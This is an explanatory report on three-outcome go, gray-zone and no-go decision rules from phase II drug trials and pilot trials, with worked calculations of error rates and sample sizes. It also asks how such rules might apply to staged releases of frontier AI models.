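# Go, gray-zone and no-go decision rules for releasing frontier AI models

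## What is a three-outcome decision rule, and what is a staged release?

A three-outcome decision rule uses two cut-offs, set before a test begins, to sort the result into go (proceed), no-go (stop), or a gray zone where the data do not settle the decision. In a drug trial, a result at or above the upper cut-off means go, a result at or below the lower one means no-go, and anything in between falls in the gray zone. Statisticians developed such rules for small trials of cancer drugs, and researchers running pilot trials use a version with traffic-light colors.

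In a staged release, an AI developer opens a new model to users step by step instead of all at once, and may hold it back for a while if test results are unclear. Like a three-outcome decision rule, this allows for an answer of "not yet". Statisticians developed three-outcome rules for clinical trials, however, and applying them to AI releases is largely this report's own inference. Neither field has established that it works.

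### The phase II trial and its two mistakes

New drugs go through trials in phases. According to *Step 3*, a guide by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), phase I enrolls 20 to 100 people and mainly studies dose and side effects. Phase II enrolls up to several hundred people with the disease and lasts from several months to two years. Phase III enrolls 300 to 3,000 people and lasts one to four years. About a third of phase II drugs move on to phase III.

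Phase II trials inform that last decision by screening drugs, which helps a developer judge whether a large and expensive trial is worth running. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI), in its dictionary entry *phase II clinical trial*, defines one as a study of whether a new treatment works for a certain disease, for example whether it shrinks a tumor. "Works" is a little strong, since the FDA warns that these studies are too small to show whether a drug will be beneficial. Shan (2025), in *A time-to-event three-outcome design for randomized phase II cancer trials*, says they stay small because money is short and because researchers want to expose as few patients as possible to a drug that may be both toxic and useless.

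In the simplest design, every patient gets the drug, and the researchers count the responders, the patients whose tumors shrink enough to qualify. Before the trial starts, they choose two response rates, one too low to be of interest (the null hypothesis) and one high enough to justify further work (the alternative hypothesis). In older cancer trials these rates were often 5% and 20%, according to Rubinstein's *Phase II design*.

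Chance can then mislead the researchers in two ways. They may go ahead with a drug for which the null hypothesis is true (a type I error, or false go), or drop a drug for which the alternative is true (a type II error, or false stop). Power is the chance of a go when the drug has the worthwhile rate. The older trials that Rubinstein describes allowed a false go 5 to 10% of the time and a false stop 10 to 20% of the time, so their designers accepted a higher risk of dropping a good drug than of promoting a bad one. A false go leads to a phase III trial of an ineffective drug, and a false stop often ends the development of a useful one, as Roychoudhury, Scheuer and Neuenschwander (2018) point out in *Beyond p-values*.

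### Twenty-seven patients

Roychoudhury and colleagues also give an example of a three-outcome rule, in which a trial tests a cancer drug on 27 patients. A true response rate of 7.5% would be too low, and 27.5% would be worthwhile. The result is no-go with zero to three responders, inconclusive with four, and go with five or more.

If each patient responds independently with probability p, the chance of exactly k responders is C(27, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁷⁻ᵏ, where C(27, k) is the number of ways to pick k patients out of 27. For the poor drug, p = 0.075, so the chance that nobody responds is 0.925²⁷, or 12.2%. The chance of one responder is 26.7%, of two 28.1%, and of three 19.0%. A no-go, which means three or fewer responders, therefore has a chance of 86.0%. The chance of exactly four responders is 9.2%, and the chance of five or more is 4.8%. The same calculation with other values of p gives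 the rest of the table.

| True response rate | No-go (0–3 responders) | Gray zone (4) | Go (5 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% (too low) | 86.0% | 9.2% | 4.8% |
| 17.5% (in between) | 28.0% | 19.7% | 52.3% |
| 27.5% (worthwhile) | 3.8% | 6.2% | 90.1% |

The 4.8% is the chance of an immediate false go, and the 3.8% is the chance of an immediate false stop. The power is 90.1%. The 86.0% is the correct-stop rate, which is the chance of an immediate no-go when stopping is right.

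A single cut-off would have to count trials with four responders as either a go or a no-go. Counting them as a no-go would raise the chance of a false stop from 3.8% to 9.9%, while counting them as a go would raise the chance of a false go from 4.8% to 14.0%. The three-outcome rule keeps both chances low by leaving those trials undecided, but someone must still decide them and may do so wrongly.

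The middle row shows that the gray zone mostly fails to catch middling drugs. A drug with a true response rate of 17.5%, halfway between poor and worthwhile, lands in it only about one time in five and gets a go more than half the time. A gray result also leans somewhat towards stopping, because four responders are about one and a half times as likely from the poor drug as from the worthwhile one (9.2% against 6.2%).

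Whether a result is "inconclusive" depends on the rule's cut-offs as well as on how the patients responded. Roychoudhury and colleagues prefer a different kind of rule, under which the decision is a go only if there is strong evidence that the drug's response rate is above 7.5% and the estimated rate is at least 17.5%. Four responders out of 27 fail both conditions, so the same data are a no-go under their rule.

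### From cancer drugs to traffic lights

The three-outcome rule goes back at least to 1992, when the statistician Barry Storer published a class of phase II designs with three possible outcomes. Wang, Chi and Lin (2025), in *Three-Outcome Dual-Criterion Randomized Phase II Clinical Trial Design*, write that Storer's innovation was to let a trial reject neither hypothesis when the observed response rate falls between the poor rate and the good rate. Sargent, Chan and Goldberg (2001), in *A three-outcome design for phase II clinical trials*, offered an alternative. They objected that the ordinary two-outcome test makes a drug's future look clearer than it is when results are "borderline".

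Both designs allow three outcomes, but they treat the middle one differently. *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria* (Wilson, Hudson and Brown, 2024) compares them. Storer wanted a middle result when the true rate is in the middle, and so limited the chance of a firm verdict there. Sargent and colleagues wanted to keep middle results to a minimum, so they limited the chance of getting one when the drug is clearly poor or clearly good. The 27-patient rule follows Sargent, which helps explain why it lets so many middling drugs through. Later statisticians extended the approach to trials with a control group, and Shan extended it to trials that measure how long patients go before their cancer grows or they die.

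Researchers running pilot trials arrived at a very similar rule with much less mathematics. A pilot is a small rehearsal for a large trial, usually run to find out whether the large one is feasible, meaning that enough patients will join, take the treatment and come back to be measured. In the pilot-trial extension of the *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting standard, Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016) asked researchers to publish any criteria they had set in advance for going on to the main trial. In *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials*, Avery, Williamson and colleagues (2017) suggested that a red, amber and green system may be preferable to a simple stop or go. Red means there are problems that can't be fixed, amber means there are problems that can be fixed, and green means there are no problems that threaten the trial.

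Use of the three colors was already growing. Herbert, Julious and Goodacre (2019), in *Progression criteria in trials with an internal pilot*, audited trials funded by a British public program. Among those with pilot criteria, 2 of the 17 approved in 2015 used the three colors, as did 16 of the 26 approved in 2016. One trial they present as a model, EASI-SWITCH, had a target of 1.7 patients per hospital per month. It would continue if it reached at least 75% of that target, add more hospitals if it reached between 50 and 75%, and probably not continue below 50%, subject to a detailed review. The middle band thus specified a definite action. Herbert and colleagues still criticized the green band, because a trial that recruited at 75% of its target and changed nothing could end up too small to answer its question.

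It is unclear whether the traffic lights derive directly from Storer and Sargent. Although the amber band is popular, Wilson and colleagues found little statistical guidance on where to put it, and they tried to provide some by treating the colors as a three-outcome test.

Opinions differ on how strictly researchers should follow the colors. Mellor, Albury and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design*, insist that researchers set the criteria before the pilot begins, because people who already know the results tend to judge them leniently. But they also call the criteria guidelines rather than strict rules, and say that red need not mean stop. In By-Band-Sleeve, a British trial of weight-loss surgery, the team had planned on 30% of eligible patients agreeing to take part, rising to 50% after 18 months. Fewer agreed, though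 more patients than expected were eligible. Avery and colleagues report that the team lowered the figures to 20% and 45%, and the main trial went ahead. That may well have been sensible, but it means the numbers fixed in advance did not by themselves decide whether the trial continued.

### Why anyone wants a middle outcome

Wilson and colleagues find three motives in the literature, and they are more different than they look.

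One reason for an undecided band is chance. In a small trial, a single patient can move the count across a cut-off, and it seems rash to let that one result decide what happens to a drug. The band reduces immediate wrong verdicts, as the 27 patients show, but whether it reduces wrong verdicts in the end depends on how well people judge the undecided cases.

Another motive for a middle outcome is to bring in other evidence and other people, since those deciding on a drug care about more than its response rate. For inconclusive trials, Roychoudhury and colleagues would look at safety, secondary measures of benefit, biological markers and particular groups of patients. Sargent and colleagues argue, and Wilson and colleagues repeat, that people who believe in a drug already find reasons to override a borderline result that technically dictates a stop, and that an official middle outcome at least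 makes this explicit. That seems right, but it allows a wide range of considerations. Wang and colleagues include commercial potential among the things to weigh after an inconclusive result.

A middle outcome can also give investigators time to fix a problem. Eight months into the pilot of SUN-D, a Japanese trial of antidepressants described by Avery and colleagues, some patients had not reached their intended dose on schedule, so the investigators made the dosing timetable more flexible and carried on. They had enough information about the problem and needed a chance to change the trial. This kind of middle outcome calls for a repair and, ideally, a check that the repair worked, whereas a result that is unclear by chance calls for more data. A rule that labels the middle outcome only "amber" doesn't specify which response is needed.

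### Releasing a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what such models can do at the time. Before release, its developer tests how useful and how dangerous it is. To measure the danger, staff and sometimes outside specialists give the model tasks from fields where competent help could do great harm, such as making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and score the results. Lower scores favor a "go" decision, unlike in a medical trial that counts patients who got better. Testers also check the safeguards, which are the trained refusals, misuse filters, monitoring, and security against theft that reduce harm from the model. A tester might spend days trying to get an answer that the model has been trained to refuse. Some developers have published policies that define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability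 at which they require stronger safeguards.

The developer can then choose a general release, a restricted release or a hold. In a general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, or anyone can download it. In a restricted release, the developer gives the model to selected users, or withholds some of its abilities, before or instead of a general release. A hold is a temporary decision not to release the model, or not to use it fully inside the company, while the developer gathers better evidence or improves the safeguards. A staged release is a sequence of such steps. For example, a developer might give a few dozen security firms access to a model that is good at finding software flaws, monitor their use for two months, and then open the model to everyone.

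A three-outcome rule connects test results to decisions. The stages of a release only describe who has access, so they don't amount to such a rule. A company can hold a model for months without saying which results would trigger or end the hold. It can also plan a restricted release from the start for a model whose test results were clear. A hold counts as a gray-zone outcome in the clinical sense only if the developer fixed the two cut-offs before seeing the scores.

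Drug companies also judge their own products to some extent, since the sponsor of a phase II trial generally decides whether to pay for phase III. But the FDA receives the study plan before the first patient takes the drug and can halt the study. A go decision in phase II also leads only to a larger trial. An AI developer may set the thresholds, run the tests and interpret the scores, including unclear ones, while under pressure from customers and competitors. Does a rule that statisticians built for drug trials still work when a company applies it to its own model?

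## How are the two cut-offs set?

In phase II designs with three outcomes, statisticians first choose the highest rates they will accept for each kind of error and for an inconclusive result. They then calculate the cut-offs and the required sample size from those rates. Shan's design for randomized cancer trials illustrates this well because the algebra is short and anyone can check the published example.

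### What the trial measures

The 27-patient trial counted patients whose tumors shrank, which is a poor measure for drugs that slow a cancer without shrinking it. Shan mentions that sorafenib shrank tumors in only 2% of patients in a phase III trial against advanced liver cancer but still meaningfully lengthened their survival. For drugs like this, researchers often measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. Each growth or death counts as one event. Untreated cancers also progress, at very different speeds, so the researchers need a control group and assign patients to the two groups at random.

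The hazard is the rate at which patients who have not yet had an event have one. The hazard ratio is the hazard on the new drug divided by the hazard in the control group. A ratio of 1 means the drug makes no difference, and a ratio of 0.65 means events occur at a 35% lower rate. Shan assumes that the ratio stays the same throughout the trial. If the hazards themselves are also steady, a ratio of 0.65 would lengthen the median time without progression from 10 months to about 15.4. Low ratios are good, so here a ratio below the lower cut-off is a go and a ratio above the upper cut-off is a no-go.

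The precision of the estimate depends on the number of events, and a trial has to enroll many more patients than the number of events it needs. In a lung cancer trial that Roychoudhury and colleagues describe, the designers expected to need about 200 patients to see 70 events.

### Four limits and what they leave over

Shan compares two possible truths. Under the null hypothesis the hazard ratio is usually 1, and under the alternative it is low enough to make the drug worth pursuing. The designers then set limits on four chances, all familiar from the 27-patient trial: α for an immediate false go, β for an immediate false stop, π for the power and c for the correct-stop rate. (Shan's own symbol for the correct-stop rate is η, which other statisticians use for something else.)

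A useless drug can get a go, a no-go or a gray result. If its chance of a wrong go is α and its chance of a correct no-go is c, its chance of a gray result is 1 − α − c. For a worthwhile drug, with a chance β of a wrong no-go and π of a correct go, the chance of a gray result is 1 − β − π. If both errors have a 15% chance and both correct verdicts have a 75% chance, each kind of drug has a 10% chance of a gray result. An ordinary two-outcome test has no gray zone, so its power is always 1 − β and its correct-stop rate is always 1 − α.

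Sargent and colleagues set up their earlier design in nearly the same way. Wilson and colleagues list its four operating characteristics as the chances of an immediate false go, an immediate false stop, a middle result under the null hypothesis and a middle result under the alternative. These four numbers determine Shan's four, and vice versa.

Storer used a stricter count, in which any result other than an immediate no-go is an error for a poor drug, and any result other than an immediate go is an error for a good one. This raises the error rates in the example above from 15% to 25%. The convention matters when someone quotes an error rate for a three-outcome rule, because the rate may or may not include gray results.

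### From the limits to the cut-offs

The calculation uses the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio, written θ, with θ₀ for its value under the null hypothesis and θ₁ for its value under the alternative. If researchers could repeat the trial many times, their estimates of θ would scatter around the true value in roughly a bell curve. The curve narrows as d, the number of events in both groups together, increases. Its standard deviation is (1 + r)/√(rd), where r is the number of patients on the new drug for each control patient.

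Let g be the go cut-off on the log scale, and let z_p be the point below which a standard bell curve has a share p of its area. The limits on false go and power each give one equation for g:

z_α = (g − θ₀)√(rd)/(1 + r)

z_π = (g − θ₁)√(rd)/(1 + r)

Subtracting the first from the second removes g and leaves z_π − z_α = (θ₀ − θ₁)√(rd)/(1 + r). Squaring both sides and solving for d gives the number of events:

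d = (z_π − z_α)²(1 + r)² / (r(θ₀ − θ₁)²)

The no-go cut-off gives a second formula of the same form, with c and β in place of π and α. When the two formulas give different numbers, Shan takes the larger and uses the surplus to raise the power or lower the chance of a false stop, because phase II should avoid discarding a drug that might work.

In Shan's example, the null hypothesis is a hazard ratio of 1 and the alternative is 0.65. The two groups are the same size, so r = 1. Each error rate may be at most 15%, and the power and correct-stop rate must each be at least 75%. Then z_α is −1.036, z_π is 0.674, and θ₀ − θ₁ is 0.431. The formula gives 4 × 1.711² / 0.431², or 63.1 events, which Shan rounds up to 64.

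With 64 events, the standard deviation of the estimated log hazard ratio is 2/√64, or 0.25. The go cut-off is 1.036 standard deviations below zero, at −0.259, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of 0.772. The no-go cut-off is 0.674 standard deviations below zero, at −0.169, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of 0.845. An estimated hazard ratio under 0.772 is a go, one over 0.845 is a no-go, and anything between is gray.

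A trial with the same 15% error rates but no gray zone would need 93 events, so the gray zone reduces the requirement by 29 events, or 31%. Wilson and colleagues argue, however, that such reductions generally disappear once mistakes made after a gray result are also counted.

The gray zone is narrow compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, so a result outside it can still be uncertain. An estimate of 0.77, which just qualifies as a go, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 to 1.26, so the data are compatible with a large benefit and also with some harm. As in the 27-patient trial, most middling drugs miss the gray zone. A drug with a true ratio of about 0.81, midway between the two hypotheses on the log scale, has only about a 14% chance of a gray result.

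### What more certainty costs

Shan tabulates many other combinations. The alternative is 0.65 in every row below. The last column uses the same formula with π = 1 − β, which removes the gray zone.

| Each error, at most | Power and correct-stop rate, at least | Chance of gray, about | Events | Gray zone (hazard ratio) | Events with no gray zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 98 | 0.772–0.844 | 142 |
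| 15% | 75% | 10% | 64 | 0.772–0.845 | 93 |
| 15% | 70% | 15% | 53 | 0.752–0.866 | 93 |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 41 | 0.769–0.849 | 62 |
| 25% | 70% | 5% | 31 | 0.785–0.828 | 40 |

Accepting a 15% chance of a gray result instead of 10%, with error rates still at 15%, reduces the number of events needed by another 11. Cutting the error rates from 20% to 10%, with the chance of a gray result still at 10%, raises the number needed from 41 to 98.

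Both of those last two trials have cut-offs of about 0.77 and 0.85, yet one makes immediate mistakes twice as often as the other. To judge a three-outcome rule, a reader therefore needs to know how much evidence it uses as well as its cut-offs.

The number of events needed depends even more on the size of the effect than on the tolerances. With error probabilities of 15% and a 75% probability of each correct verdict, 25 events are enough if the alternative hypothesis is a hazard ratio of 0.5, but 142 are needed if it is 0.75. The formula divides by the square of the distance between the two hypotheses on the log scale, so halving that distance quadruples the number of events.

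### Why the designers must choose the size of the zone

Many ordinary trials already have a kind of middle result. At an interim analysis, researchers look at the data partway through and may stop early if the drug is clearly working or clearly failing. Otherwise they continue. Shan points out that nobody limits the chance of continuing, which is usually high whether or not the drug works. No limit is needed because the trial will collect more data anyway.

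If a trial ends with a gray result, the researchers have spent the money and treated the patients without getting a verdict, and no more data are coming. Shan therefore requires the designers to set the chance of a gray result in advance, through the power and the correct-stop rate.

Shan's second example has both kinds of middle result. It adds one interim analysis to the trial above, after 33 of a planned 66 events. The trial stops there only if the estimated hazard ratio is above 1.15, which suggests that patients on the new drug are doing worse. The bell-curve formula gives a useless drug about a 66% chance of passing this check, and a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.65 a 95% chance. The chance of a gray result at the final analysis is back to about 10%.

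Holtan, Steen and colleagues (2012), in *Gemcitabine and Irinotecan as First-Line Therapy for Carcinoma of Unknown Primary*, used such a plan in a real trial, for patients whose cancer had spread from a site that doctors could not find. The researchers considered a response rate of 20% inactive and 40% promising. In the second group of patients, the trial would stop if two or fewer of the first 13 responded, and otherwise grow to 25. At 25 patients, six or fewer responders would mean "not promising", seven "inconclusive", and eight or more "promising". A binomial calculation shows how different the two middle results are:

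| True response rate | Chance of continuing after 13 patients | Chance of ending inconclusive at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (inactive) | 50% | 9% |
| 40% (promising) | 94% | 7% |

The inconclusive band never came into play. Two of the 15 patients whom the researchers could evaluate responded, and the treatment missed its criteria.

### Other ways to draw the zone

Shan's go cut-off of 0.772 is a much weaker result than the 0.65 that made the drug worth pursuing, so a drug can receive a go decision with an estimate that would disappoint its developer. Several other designs address this by including the size of the benefit in the rule.

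*Decision-making in early clinical drug development* (Frewer, Mitchell and colleagues, 2016) calculates the cut-offs from two reference values. The target value is the effect the developer hopes for. The lower reference value is a borderline useful effect, such as that of a mildly effective competitor. *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* (Thömmes, Sailer and colleagues, 2022) repeats the example of a phase II cancer trial in which the expected median time without progression was 10 months on the control treatment. The target was 14.6 months (a hazard ratio of 0.68), and the lower reference value was 12 months (a hazard ratio of 0.83).

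The rule was to go if the estimate was below 0.72, stop if it was 0.86 or above, and "consider" in between. The cut-offs differ from the reference values because they apply to an estimate, which chance can push either way, while the reference values describe the drug's true effect. The designers wanted a 90% chance of go or consider if the drug met its target, and at most a 20% chance of go if it only reached the lower reference value. They also capped the chance of a consider result at 30%. In that case, the team would turn to other measures of benefit.

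Whether a rule stays under such a cap depends on how good the drug really is. Using the same bell-curve arithmetic, the published cut-offs and the 90% requirement imply roughly a 62% chance of go and a 28% chance of consider for a drug that meets its target. For a drug at the lower reference value, the chance of consider is above 35%. So the cap probably applied only to drugs that meet the target.

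Roychoudhury and colleagues prefer a dual-criterion design, which requires both strong evidence and a large enough estimated effect. In their lung cancer trial, a go required a one-sided p-value below 0.1, meaning that a useless drug would produce a result this good less than 10% of the time. It also required an estimated hazard ratio of 0.70 or lower, because experts thought a drug had to add at least two months without progression to matter. Meeting both criteria is a go, meeting neither is a no-go, and meeting only one is inconclusive.

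With 52 events, an estimated ratio of 0.70 is just significant, so the two criteria coincide and there is no gray zone. The designers chose 70 events to have a better chance of recognizing a very good drug. Significance then begins at 0.736, so estimates between 0.70 and 0.736 are significant but show too small a benefit to matter. The chance of such a result is below 10% for every true ratio that Roychoudhury and colleagues tabulate. Extra events create a gray zone here because a larger trial can detect smaller benefits, whereas in Shan's design they can shrink the gray zone until it disappears.

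Adding patients also cannot raise the chance of a go decision for a drug whose true ratio is exactly 0.70, because the trial's estimate is about equally likely to fall above or below 0.70. Roychoudhury and colleagues report that some reviewers took this 50% chance as a sign that the trial was too small.

An estimated hazard ratio of 0.77 would be a go in Shan's example, a "consider" in Frewer and colleagues' trial and a no-go in the lung cancer trial. The rules don't contradict each other, because the trials have different purposes. But the cut-offs depend heavily on how much benefit is judged to be enough, and statistics alone can't settle that.

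Wang and colleagues combine the two ideas for trials that count responders in two groups. If the new drug does not beat the control by a set margin, the result is a no-go. If it does, the result is a go when enough patients on the new drug responded and inconclusive otherwise. In their main comparison, this method needs 26.7% to 51.7% fewer patients than the conventional calculation but has slightly less power. But the chance of an inconclusive result can be large. One of their designs uses only 30 patients to tell a 40% response rate from a 20% control rate. With that design, a useless drug has a 43% chance of an inconclusive result, slightly more than its chance of a no-go. In Shan's example, a useless drug's chance of an inconclusive result was held to 10%.

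Bayesian versions put the cut-offs on probabilities instead of estimates. The statistician starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each response rate is before the trial, and updates it with the data. In *BOP2-DC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2021), a go requires a high enough probability that the drug beats a lower reference value and a high enough probability that it reaches a clinically meaningful one. Failing both tests is a no-go, and passing only one is a "consider". A typical prior in this design carries as much weight as a fifth of one patient, so the result depends almost entirely on the data. A computer search then picks the probability cut-offs that keep false go and false stop within limits that the designers must still choose first.

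Zhao and colleagues also limit what they call the false consider rate, which is the chance of a middle result, or "consider", for a futile drug or for an effective one, whichever is larger. They set the limit at 20% and simulated 10,000 trials of up to 40 patients, treating a 20% response rate as futile and 40% as effective. In the version that maximizes power, the chance of "consider" was 18.1% for the futile drug and 10.5% for the effective one. It was 34.0% for a drug with a true response rate of 28%, just below the 30% they counted as clinically meaningful. They see this as an advantage because researchers can then weigh other evidence about a borderline drug.

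Guo, Hui and Zhong (2023), in *Single-arm phase II three-outcome designs with handling of over-running/under-running*, place the null hypothesis in the middle. Clinicians might say, for example, that a response rate below 15% is clearly of no interest and that one above 25% is clearly of interest. The trial can end in a go or a no-go only if there is strong evidence that the true rate lies outside this range. Otherwise, it is inconclusive.

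They also describe a cancer drug, which they leave unnamed because it was still in development. Its developers had set the cut-offs at the response rates where their next step would change. Above 50%, they would run a phase III trial of the drug alone. Between 30 and 50%, they would test it together with an existing treatment. Below 30%, they would stop work on it for that cancer.

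## What does a gray zone cost once someone must resolve it?

When a drug trial ends in the gray zone, the developer must still eventually decide whether to pay for the next trial, which amounts to a go or a no-go. Shan's error rates and those of Sargent and colleagues leave out mistakes in that decision, but Wilson and colleagues count them.

### Counting the later mistakes

A poor drug can get a go at once, or it can get a gray result and then a go from the people who resolve it. Wilson and colleagues write η₀ for the chance that these people say go when the right answer is stop, and η₁ for the chance that they say stop when the right answer is go. These are the gray-zone error rates, and they give the full error rates:

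false go = immediate false go + η₀ × chance of a gray result for a poor drug

false stop = immediate false stop + η₁ × chance of a gray result for a worthwhile drug

If both values of η are 0, the judgment is perfect. If both are 0.5, the people might as well toss a coin.

In Shan's 64-event trial, each immediate error has a 15% chance, and each kind of drug has about a 10% chance of a gray result. If a coin toss decides the gray results, each full error rate is about 15% + 0.5 × 10%, or 20%.

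A gray zone followed by a coin toss should be compared fairly with a trial that has the same 64 events and one cut-off. If the cut-off is a hazard ratio of 0.806, midway between the two hypotheses on the log scale, each hypothesis lies 0.86 standard deviations from it, and each error has a chance of about 19.5%. The gray zone with a coin toss does no better than this.

The table applies the formulas to other ways of resolving a gray result. The last column gives the number of events that a trial with one cut-off would need to achieve the same error rates.

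| Decision after a gray result | False go | False stop | Events needed with one cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 15% | 15% | 93 |
| Wrong one time in five | 17% | 17% | 79 |
| Coin toss | 20% | 20% | 62 |
| Always go | 25% | 15% | 64 |
| Always stop | 15% | 25% | 64 |

The first row shows that the 29-event saving in Shan's example is real only if the people who resolve gray results never make a mistake. If a coin toss settled gray results, the designers would need the 98-event trial from Shan's list to hold the full error rates at 15%. That trial has a 10% chance of each immediate error and a 10% chance of a gray result, and it needs five more events than a single cut-off does.

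The coin toss does slightly worse than one cut-off because it ignores where in the gray zone the estimate falls. A hazard ratio of 0.78 is gray but points towards a worthwhile drug, while 0.84 points towards a useless one. Someone who followed the estimate would be wrong a little less than half the time, but would in effect be using a single cut-off of 0.806.

The correction matters more when gray results are common. Wang and colleagues report that their method needs 37% to 57% fewer patients than the conventional calculation when both error rates are capped at 10%, but they do not count errors made after an inconclusive result. One of their designs uses 72 patients to tell a 50% response rate from a 30% control rate. In that design, a useless drug has a 9% chance of an immediate go and a 36% chance of an inconclusive result. If a coin toss settles inconclusive results, the full false-go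 rate is 27%.

### How good the judgment has to be

Wilson and colleagues' main example is a pilot trial that measures adherence, the share of patients who take their treatment as prescribed. A true rate of 50% is poor and one of 70% is promising. The false-go rate may be at most 5% and the false-stop rate at most 10%.

A design with a single cut-off needs 53 patients to meet those limits. Designers need only 42 if they count only immediate errors, as Sargent and colleagues did, and accept up to a 10% chance of a gray result for each kind of treatment. If they settle gray results with a coin toss and count the resulting errors too, they need at least 52 patients, one fewer than with a single cut-off. A binomial calculation shows that a 52-patient design can meet the limits if the coin decides only trials in which exactly 32 patients adhere.

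(The article gives the false-stop limit for the 52-patient design as 20% in one place and 10% elsewhere. Only 10% fits, since a single cut-off with a 20% limit would need about 37 patients.)

η must be 0.2 to reduce the sample by about a fifth, to 41. Stopping if 23 or fewer patients adhere and going if 28 or more do reproduces the error rates that Wilson and colleagues report for this design. The immediate error rates are then only 1.4% for a false go and 4.1% for a false stop. But a poor treatment has a 16% chance of a gray result and a promising one has a 29% chance, so the design depends heavily on the people who resolve those results. If they do no better than a coin toss, the false-go rate is 9.4% and the false-stop rate is 18.8%, nearly twice the limits.

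They can't get to 0.2 by studying the adherence figure more closely, because it contains no further information about the true rate. They need another measurement correlated with adherence, and Wilson and colleagues suggest retention, the share of patients who stay in the trial. If almost everyone stayed, true adherence may well be higher than the estimate, but how much higher depends on a correlation that is hard to judge when planning the trial.

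They therefore recommend assuming 0.5 by default. Dehbi and Hackshaw had made the same assumption in *Sample size calculation in randomised phase II selection trials* (2020), for trials used to choose between two promising drugs. When the two response rates are close, researchers choose on other grounds, such as side effects. If those grounds are unrelated to response, they pick the more effective drug half the time.

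### The price of catching borderline cases

A narrow gray zone misses most middling treatments, so Wilson and colleagues also calculated how many patients a pilot would need to catch most of them. They took a treatment with a true adherence of 60%, halfway between poor and promising, and required that it get a clear verdict at most 40% of the time. If a coin toss settles gray results and the limits on both errors stay the same, the pilot needs 98 patients instead of 52. Each extra gray result adds half a mistake on average, so the trial needs more data to stay within those limits.

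If the pilot can't enroll more patients, its error rates rise instead. With 30 patients and a single cut-off, Wilson and colleagues' example has an 18% chance of a false go and an 8% chance of a false stop. Adding a gray zone from 16 to 20 adherent patients reduces the chance of a clear verdict on the middling treatment from 100% to 35%. It also raises the false-go rate to 22% and the false-stop rate to 21%. The immediate error rates in this design are only about 2% each, so looking at those alone would understate the total error rates roughly tenfold.

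Better judgment reduces the number of extra patients a gray zone requires. *Three-outcome clinical trial design (tout)*, the guide to Wilson and colleagues' software, has an example with a looser false-stop limit of 20% and at least an even chance of a gray result at 60% adherence. The trial needs 66 patients if a coin toss resolves gray results, and 46 if η₀ is 0.3 and η₁ is 0.4. A single cut-off would still need only about 37.

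### When a gray result leads to a fix

After a gray result, investigators running a pilot trial might replace postal questionnaires with phone calls to get more patients to respond. The adjustment effect, τ, is how much such a change shifts the quantity the pilot measured. If true adherence is 60% and τ is 5 percentage points, adherence in the main trial will be 65%.

In Wilson and colleagues' calculations, the option of fixing a treatment makes the pilot's task harder, because it changes what counts as a mistake. If a fix is known to add 12.5 percentage points to adherence, a treatment with 57.5% adherence would reach 70%, so dropping it counts as a false stop.

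If that treatment gets a gray result, a coin toss drops it half the time. To keep false stops at 10%, it can get a gray result at most 20% of the time and must get an immediate go at least 80% of the time. But nobody makes the fix after an immediate go, so a treatment with 50% adherence must still get an immediate go no more than 5% of the time. Distinguishing 57.5% adherence from 50%, instead of 70% from 50% as before, takes 275 patients.

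As a result of the 80% figure, most treatments that need the fix go ahead without it. The formula doesn't count this as a mistake, because 57.5% is above the rate defined as poor.

Wilson and colleagues give sample sizes for several other fixes, all with a coin toss and the same limits of 5% and 10%:

| Points the fix adds to adherence | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52 |
| exactly 5 | 71 |
| between 1 and 5 | 87 |
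| between 0 and 5 | 93 |
| exactly 10 | 158 |
| exactly 12.5 | 275 |
| between 10 and 15 | 620 |

The fix's largest possible effect matters most, because it determines how weak a treatment can be and still be worth rescuing. Its smallest possible effect matters too. If the fix adds exactly 5 points, a treatment at 50% will reach 55%, so going ahead with it after a gray result is no longer a false go, as it would be if the fix might add nothing. When the effect is uncertain, the designers have to allow for the fix failing and also avoid rejecting treatments that it would save if it worked.

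The team may learn during the pilot how well the fix is likely to work, which would lower η. But even if they knew τ exactly, they would still be unsure of the adherence rate they were adding it to.

All of this assumes the designers can predict the fix. Wilson and colleagues doubt that they usually can, since a main purpose of many pilots is to find problems nobody foresaw. When the fix cannot be predicted, the upper cut-off is still useful because it identifies treatments that can go ahead unchanged. The lower one becomes somewhat arbitrary, and it may force the team to stop even though they have just seen what went wrong and believe they can repair it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an unplanned fix may need a second pilot, which could be the first part of the main trial, to check that it works as expected.

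Some teams plan the size of the change without predicting its effect. *Reducing the urge to be physically active in patients with anorexia nervosa*, the protocol for a small trial of virtual reality therapy, splits the amber zone at the cut-off of an ordinary hypothesis test, with major changes called for in one part and minor changes in the other. The researchers will know roughly how much to change, but they will still have to find out whether the change worked.

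### People who lean towards going ahead

Wilson and colleagues call a coin toss a conservative assumption, but that is true only if the people resolving gray results have no preference. A team that has spent years on a treatment may want to continue. Wilson and colleagues model this preference by setting η₀ above 0.5 and η₁ below it, with the two adding up to 1. If η₀ is 0.8 and η₁ is 0.2, the team says go after 80% of gray results, whether the treatment is poor or promising.

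They found that this bias had little effect on the optimal design in their adherence example, probably because the search for an optimal design can move the cut-offs. Resolving a gray-zone result with a weighted coin adds no more information about the treatment than using a fair one, so the best design again has almost no gray zone, and the bias affects very few decisions.

That doesn't help a team whose cut-offs and sample size are already fixed. In the 64-event trial, turning the same 80% of gray results into go decisions raises the false-go rate from 20% to 23% and lowers the false-stop rate to 17%. If every gray result becomes a go, the false-go rate is 25%, and only the lower bar for a no-go, a hazard ratio of 0.845, affects the decision.

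The effect is much larger in Wang and colleagues' 72-patient trial, where over a third of useless drugs get an inconclusive result. The false-go rate is 9% before anyone resolves those results. It rises to 38% if the team goes ahead after 80% of them, and to 45% if it goes ahead after all of them. In that last case, a drug goes forward whenever it has at least one more responder than the control. The published cut-offs are the same in every case, so an outsider who knows only those can't tell how often a useless drug will go forward.

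### Why keep a gray zone at all

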